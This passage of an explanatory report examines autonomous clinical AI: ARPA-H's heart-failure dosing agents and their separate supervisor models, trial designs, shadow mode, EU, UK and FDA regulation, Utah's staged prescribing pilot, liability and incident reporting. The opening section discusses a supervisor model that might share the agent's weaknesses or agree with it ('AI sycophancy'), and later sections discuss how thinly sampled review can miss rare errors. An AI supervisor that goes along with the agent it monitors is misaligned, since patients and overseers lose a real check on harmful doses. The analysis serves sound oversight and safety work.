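ARPA-H recognises this danger and requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately, partly to avoid what it calls "AI sycophancy", which here would mean a supervisor that tends to agree with the agent. But separate teams can still build systems with the same weaknesses. ARPA-H has ruled out developing a new foundation model (the large general-purpose model on which such systems run), so every team will start from an existing one, and only a few companies make the best ones. UpDoc (2026) names OpenAI and Microsoft among those joining its project. If the supervisor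 ran on a model closely related to the agent's, both might misinterpret the same phrase in the same way.

Even if the agent and its supervisor ran on different models, a mistyped potassium result could mislead both, because they will use the same health records. In the example of the collapse, the supervisor could catch the mistake if it listened to the recording, but probably not if it received only the agent's summary.

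The institutions also overlap. Vakili and his co-founder Ashwin Nayak are on the Stanford faculty, and Stanford's supervisor will have to assess UpDoc's agent. This makes the Johns Hopkins evaluation more important, although the same people do not necessarily work on both, and ARPA-H requires teams to disclose conflicts of interest.

Finding the errors that both systems miss requires information from outside them. Clinicians could independently review a random sample of decisions, including those the supervisor let through. If they reviewed 1,000 and found 30 serious errors, of which the supervisor had flagged 24, its sensitivity would be about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. A more accurate agent would require a larger sample. With three serious errors per 1,000 decisions, clinicians would have to review about 10,000 to find 30.

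Evaluators can avoid some of that work by planting errors and counting how many the supervisor catches, though invented errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The Johns Hopkins laboratory will test the agents on difficult and unusual cases. In real use, some wrong doses would show up in the next blood test and others in hospital admissions. A misheard symptom might go unnoticed unless someone checked the recording or phoned the patient.

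Safe mode also needs a fallback, because if the supervisor stops an agent that manages treatment for thousands of patients, people would have to take over the drug changes. The programme exists because there are too few people to do that work.

### Tests at Kaiser Permanente and Duke

Kaiser researchers will first run the agents on existing health records from Northern California. They will then build the more accurate ones into clinics' routines under a cardiologist's oversight. The last steps are a pilot study and a randomised trial with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres.

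ARPA-H says that Kaiser will also run agents in shadow mode, and Atman plans a shadow study of its own at one centre. In shadow mode, an agent receives real patients' data and makes decisions, but nobody acts on them. Researchers can look for dangerous decisions without exposing anyone to harm. If the treating clinicians do not see the agent's decisions, they cannot be influenced by them, so comparing the agent's decisions with the clinicians' avoids the automation bias that complicated ASSIST-HF.

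In shadow mode, if the agent would have doubled a dose but the doctor left it unchanged, the patient's next blood test reflects the doctor's choice. Nobody learns what the agent's dose would have done or how the agent would have handled the result. Disagreement with the doctor also doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, so independent experts have to judge who was right. Hodson cites registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the recommended drug classes, so an agent that always agreed with current practice would be a poor one.

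Kaiser Permanente's trial may not test autonomy. Kaiser writes that half of the patients and their doctors will "receive assistance" from the agent in making treatment decisions. If a doctor still makes each decision, a good result would show that the agent helps doctors, but would provide little evidence about how it performs without them.

The trial is large enough to detect a big benefit but could miss a smaller, worthwhile one. If 10% of patients in usual care die or enter hospital with heart failure during follow-up, a trial with 1,250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 6.9%. That is a reduction of roughly 30%, similar to the effect of rapid titration by clinicians in STRONG-HF. ARPA-H allows 15 months for the final phase, including up to three for getting started, so patients who join late will have only a few months of follow-up.

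Duke leads a consortium of rural clinics and five health systems that will test agents on two different electronic record systems. This variety is useful because an agent that reads one hospital's records correctly may misread another's. Manesh Patel, the Duke cardiologist who leads the work, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof". According to Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, the project will evaluate both the supervisor and the agents, and compare the agents with data from the American Heart Association's registries.

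ARPA-H wants the health systems to compare an agent with usual care. As in ASSIST-HF, more frequent contact alone could explain any benefit. A trial would have to randomise patients between the agent with and without clinician approval of its decisions to test whether it can safely act alone.

The FDA application is due at month 24, before the large randomised studies begin. The companies may have results from smaller studies by then, and Tempus plans a prospective study at several centres. But the application will probably rely mainly on simulated patients, comparisons with cardiologists and shadow studies, none of which can show whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

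### Support and criticism

The strongest argument for ADVOCATE is that many patients would otherwise get no specialist care. ARPA-H estimates that more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease, most of which can be treated with inexpensive drugs. An agent that made occasional mistakes could still save lives if it got effective drugs to people who aren't getting them. Warraich also sees the programme as a way to make regulators and companies settle how to oversee such software. He points out that the FDA cannot authorise "an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has welcomed the programme's work on continuous monitoring.

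John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, supports AI that helps doctors reach more patients. But he says autonomous AI "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety", because mistakes in heart care can kill. The American Heart Association supports the programme and is a partner in Duke's consortium, though it says it does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists.

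Whyte's objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. If a patient has good readings and has given a clear answer about fainting, a small increase in a beta-blocker is easy to reverse. Starting an MRA in a patient with weak kidneys and no recent blood test could kill the patient before anyone notices the problem. ARPA-H's plan allows for this distinction, but whether patients benefit depends on where each health system sets the boundary.

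Little has changed since the awards. Daniel Yazdi, a cardiologist and UpDoc's clinical product lead, was due to explain the company's approach at a seminar on 23 October, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Agentic AI in Cardiovascular Care Delivery* (2026). The first independent test of the agents, on synthetic patients, should begin around June 2027.

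## Regulation and liability when no clinician reviews the decision

ADVOCATE's agents will need the FDA's permission before doctors can prescribe them in ordinary care, and Vara needed a European certificate before it could sell software that clears mammograms on its own. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on medical software that decides a case without a clinician. Regulators assess each product for a stated use, and the evidence they expect depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

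### Device classes in the EU

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves, but a notified body must assess devices in the higher classes. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 sets the class by the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause.

| Worst result | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
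| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

The rule does not mention autonomy, so software that a radiologist checks and software that nobody checks can be in the same class. It can also be interpreted in different ways. A missed cancer can kill, but Vara is certified as Class IIb and DERM as Class III. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for Class III devices but not for Class IIb software, so the class affects what outsiders can learn.

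In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower classes, and some of these would no longer need a notified body. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, little would change, and almost all medical software would stay in Class IIa or above. Under either interpretation, software that rules out cancer is unlikely to be placed in Class I.

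### Does Article 14 require a person to review each case?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body, as most do. Under the Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit its risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

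- understand its limits and monitor it for unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation
- stop it in a safe state

Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene, but not that they review each case. Its last paragraph supports this reading. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no similar rule for medical decisions, though the legislators could have included one.

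One possible objection is that nobody can override an output they never see. A radiologist may have the power to reverse any of 20,000 automatic all-clears, but has no reason to open a particular one. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" makes it hard to argue that this power implies a duty to look at every mammogram. A stronger objection would be that oversight is not *effective* if a screening programme could take years to notice a rise in missed cancers.

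The "safe state" also differs between the two kinds of care. Screening can return to human reading if there are enough radiologists. An agent for heart failure has no equally safe way to stop. Freezing all doses prevents a harmful increase, but it also keeps a patient whose blood pressure is falling on a dose that is already too high.

### When the duties start

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delays mainly to the lack of finished technical standards.

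According to Cooley, if a manufacturer's software is already on the market by August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant changes, even those that would help the software find more cancers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect public screening programmes if they count as authorities.

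Article 14 of the AI Act might never apply directly to medical devices. The reform that would change Rule 11 would also move medical devices to a different part of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that, after the move, the high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* dates the reform to 16 December 2025. The European Parliament had tried and failed to make the same move in the Omnibus. The trade association MedTech Europe now calls the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its concerns. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the version approved by Parliament's public health committee largely keeps the Commission's proposal.

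Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the move because safeguards would depend on later acts with no guaranteed timing or scope. *Artificial intelligence*, by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, argues that the move makes no difference to what developers must do, since the same requirements would have passed into device law. Team-NB may be right about the eventual rules, but Health Action International's concern about timing remains. Vara already has permission to clear mammograms on its own, so any gap before the later acts would affect a product that hospitals can buy now.

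### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use the same four class names but follow older EU rules. Much software that would be Class IIa or higher in the EU is therefore Class I in Britain, and its maker can register it without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates devices, plans to raise the class of such software. The class would depend on how serious the illness is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

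British hospitals can use devices with a European certificate, as they do with DERM, and the agency has proposed accepting these certificates indefinitely. If it did, the EU's decisions on Rule 11 would affect which devices the NHS could buy. The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. Its clearest limits on AI autonomy come from the health service, through NICE's conditions for DERM and the requirement for two human readers in breast screening.

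### The FDA's three routes

Most AI devices reach the American market by one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's insulin software took this route.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and nothing equivalent on the market. Later products can then use it as their comparison for a 510(k).
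- **Premarket approval (PMA).** The highest-risk devices need evidence of safety and effectiveness in their own right, usually from clinical trials.

An agent that adjusts four classes of heart drug has no obvious equivalent on the market, so it would probably need either De Novo classification or premarket approval. If the FDA chose De Novo, competitors could then apply by showing that their agents were equivalent to the first one authorized.

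### Software that needs no clearance

Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device in the United States. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
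3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms or photographs of moles fails the first condition, even if a doctor checks every result. HeartLogic fails it too, because it analyses sensor signals. A program that lists treatment options for a heart failure patient, based on disease stage and guidelines, can meet all four.

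Under the guidance, one version of a program could count as a device while another version does not. An assistant like SIRIO-HF, the language model tested in Stevenage, uses blood results and measurements taken at visits and shows a cardiologist its reasons. It might not count as a device in the United States, provided the cardiologist could check those reasons properly. It would count as one if it used continuous sensor readings, or if it sent the same dose advice straight to the patient, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals.

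The ability to check the software's reasoning matters to the FDA because of automation bias, which the agency divides into following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers both more likely when there is little time. A program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours therefore remains a device, while one that predicts longer-term risk from similar data may be exempt. According to National Law Review, the agency now also considers the level of automation under the fourth condition.

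To meet that condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data used, the logic and the validation results in plain language. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data. These disclosures are useful, but they show only that a clinician *could* check a recommendation. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers could see the whole mammogram but still caught far fewer of the cancers the software missed than they did without its help. The FDA mentions that developers may sometimes need usability tests, but a more relevant test would be to give clinicians some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

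### Updates agreed in advance

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can avoid a new application for each significant change by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

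A plan for mammography software might allow retraining on images from a new machine if the retrained version matched the old one's sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of mammograms. This would prevent some of the drift that Kelly and colleagues saw in London. But interval cancers after the update would take years to appear, so the plan would also need criteria for withdrawing an update that later looked harmful.

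Small changes can also add up. If a program's plan allows each update to lower sensitivity by one percentage point from the previous version, five updates can take it from 90% to 85% without breaking the plan. Comparing every update with the originally authorised version would prevent this.

### Staged withdrawal of review in Utah

FDA clearance does not determine who may prescribe. McGuireWoods expects state laws on the practice of medicine to keep clinical AI in a supporting role. Utah is testing an exception with a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October and lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions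 for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

Nolla's pilot moves in three stages from case-by-case approval towards monitored autonomy. The last column applies the rule of three, assuming reviewers find no serious errors and would recognise one if they saw it.

| Patients | What a physician does | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | 3/100 = 3% |
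| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 3/400 = 0.75% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

After 500 patients, the bound is 0.6%. The first stage exposes common faults well, but a serious error that occurs in 1% of prescriptions has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 500 patients is 61%.

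The weekly sample provides even weaker oversight. If the software treats 1,000 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them, an error that affects one patient in 1,000 will happen about once a week, but the physician will see one only about once a year.

This may be enough for acne creams. The usual harm is sore or peeling skin, which patients notice and can end by stopping the cream. Some drugs carry other risks, such as retinoids, which doctors avoid in pregnancy, but the list of drugs is short enough that the software can include a question about each exception.

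The same numbers would be a poor basis for releasing a heart failure agent. A patient might have 12 dose decisions in a few months, so with an error rate of 0.6% per decision, about 7% of patients would experience at least one serious error. A physician who reviews a dose the next day can judge whether it looked reasonable, but doesn't yet know how it affected the patient's potassium. The patients at greatest risk are also a minority, so there is less data on them. If 50 of the first 500 patients have weak kidneys and none is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm in that group is 6%.

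A scheme for heart failure could keep the stages but make each one depend on patient follow-up. It could, for example, require blood results after each dose change from several thousand patients, and count those with poor kidney function or low blood pressure separately. Utah's renewal pilot covers drugs for chronic disease, but renewing a dose that a patient already tolerates is easier than choosing the next dose.

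### Who pays for a missed cancer?

Suppose software clears a woman's mammogram and no radiologist opens it. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a specialist sees a faint shadow in the same place on the old image.

The radiologist on duty is unlikely to be sued. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that accountability normally follows whoever made the decision, and becomes unclear when no clinician reviewed it. But the hospital chose the software and had a duty to run a reasonably safe service. A patient's case against the hospital would be strong if it had ignored a warning about its new mammography machine, and weak if it had used a certified product as instructed and monitored it properly.

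A patient's claim against the maker depends on whether the product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the patient would not have to prove that the company was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient showed that one was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove.

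A missed cancer does not necessarily mean the software is defective. A test with a sensitivity of 97% misses three cancers in 100 even when it works as described. To prove a defect, the patient would need to show something more, such as a fault in an update, performance below what the maker promised, or a cancer so obvious that nobody would expect the software to miss it, rather than a faint shadow.

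A woman whose cancer the software missed must also prove that the miss harmed her. In Córdoba, nearly all the cancers that the software cleared had also been missed by one of the two radiologists, so the maker could argue that a human might have missed hers too. If she died, her family would find it even harder to prove that the delay caused her death. Suppose 90 of 100 such women survive with prompt diagnosis and 80 after a delay. Of the 20 who die after a delay, ten would have died anyway, so no family can show that the delay was *more likely than not* the cause.

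In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords applied this reasoning to a human error. A doctor had told a man that a lump was harmless, and the resulting delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The court rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Many American states do compensate patients for the lost chance itself. It can also be easier to prove a claim for having needed harsher treatment, such as chemotherapy that an earlier diagnosis would have avoided.

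### Who pays for a harmful dose?

Suppose an agent in the United States raises a man's MRA dose based on a four-month-old potassium result. Six days later he collapses, and the hospital measures a dangerously high potassium level.

His evidence is much better than hers because the new dose, the old result and the high potassium all have dates, and a doctor can explain how one led to the next. The maker may be liable if the agent should have refused to act on an old result. The health system may be liable if it had switched off that check or had let the agent make this kind of change without a signature. The doctor who prescribed the agent never saw the new dose but did decide that the agent was suitable for this patient, and could be at fault if the patient had advanced kidney disease.

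The FDA's review route also affects an injured patient's claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims about the safety or effectiveness of a device with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval blocks most such claims. Premarket approval is the more demanding review, so a company that accepts it gets stronger protection from lawsuits, and an injured patient may have more trouble recovering money.

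Good records would help establish what happened. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe software that checks an agent's proposed actions and records the data, the rules in force and the verdict for each. Every entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The team has tested the design only on past records, and acknowledges that the chain alone cannot stop someone with privileged access from cutting it short or replacing it. Such a log would show the old potassium result, but it would not show a misheard symptom unless it also kept the recording of the conversation.

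McGuireWoods advises health providers to review their malpractice insurance and their contracts with software companies. A contract can determine whether the hospital or the software company ultimately pays, but it does not reduce what the patient has to prove.

### Consent and the right to ask for a person

Patients at Chelsea and Westminster can refuse assessment by DERM. Brown and Yamoah describe much weaker protections for patients in tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify chest X-rays with no trained reader on site. They report that patients do not learn that AI analysed the image or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to request a human check. Their paper relies on published accounts of the programmes, not interviews, and they note that nobody has systematically studied what these patients understand.

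In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions that use health data also need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tight limits for health data. Discharging a patient from an urgent cancer pathway probably counts as a significant effect. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation will add little, because its list of covered uses leaves out most medical devices.

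A right to challenge a decision is most useful to someone who suspects a mistake. A man who feels faint after a dose increase can ask for a doctor, but a woman given an all-clear has no reason to, so she would need the option of a doctor before the software reads her mammogram.

Letting women ask for a radiologist to read their mammograms would take little time if few of them asked. If 5% of the women whose mammograms Transpara cleared in Córdoba had asked for one radiologist's reading, the extra work would have taken roughly 17 to 50 hours over the whole trial. The choice would help less if women did not understand the question, so Brown and Yamoah also want human override to be a structural requirement.

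### Recalls, and the errors nobody reports

Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, in 182 separate events (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, JAMA Health Forum). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls.

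These numbers don't give an error rate for autonomous software. Most of the devices assist a clinician, and a recall can mean anything from a software patch to removal from the market. Faults are also more likely to be found in widely used devices. The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some problems, but a product with no recalls may have faults that nobody has noticed.

Reports of harm are no more complete. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. The EU has similar rules for serious incidents. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of such reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

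Reporting rules depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. When software misses a cancer, a doctor has to diagnose it, find out that software cleared the earlier mammogram, have someone look at that image again, and treat the miss as a possible device failure rather than an expected false negative. If each of the last three steps happens half the time, the maker or regulator learns of one missed cancer in eight. When a radiologist reads every mammogram, the department knows who read each one and may already review that radiologist's missed cancers.

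Harm from a dose chosen by software can also go unreported. An emergency doctor who finds high potassium in a patient taking an MRA will recognise a familiar side effect, but may not know that software chose the dose. Printing "dose set by software" on the prescription record would help. A screening programme could check the cancer registry for patients whose mammograms were cleared automatically, and send every match to the software's maker and the regulator without waiting for a doctor to suspect the software.
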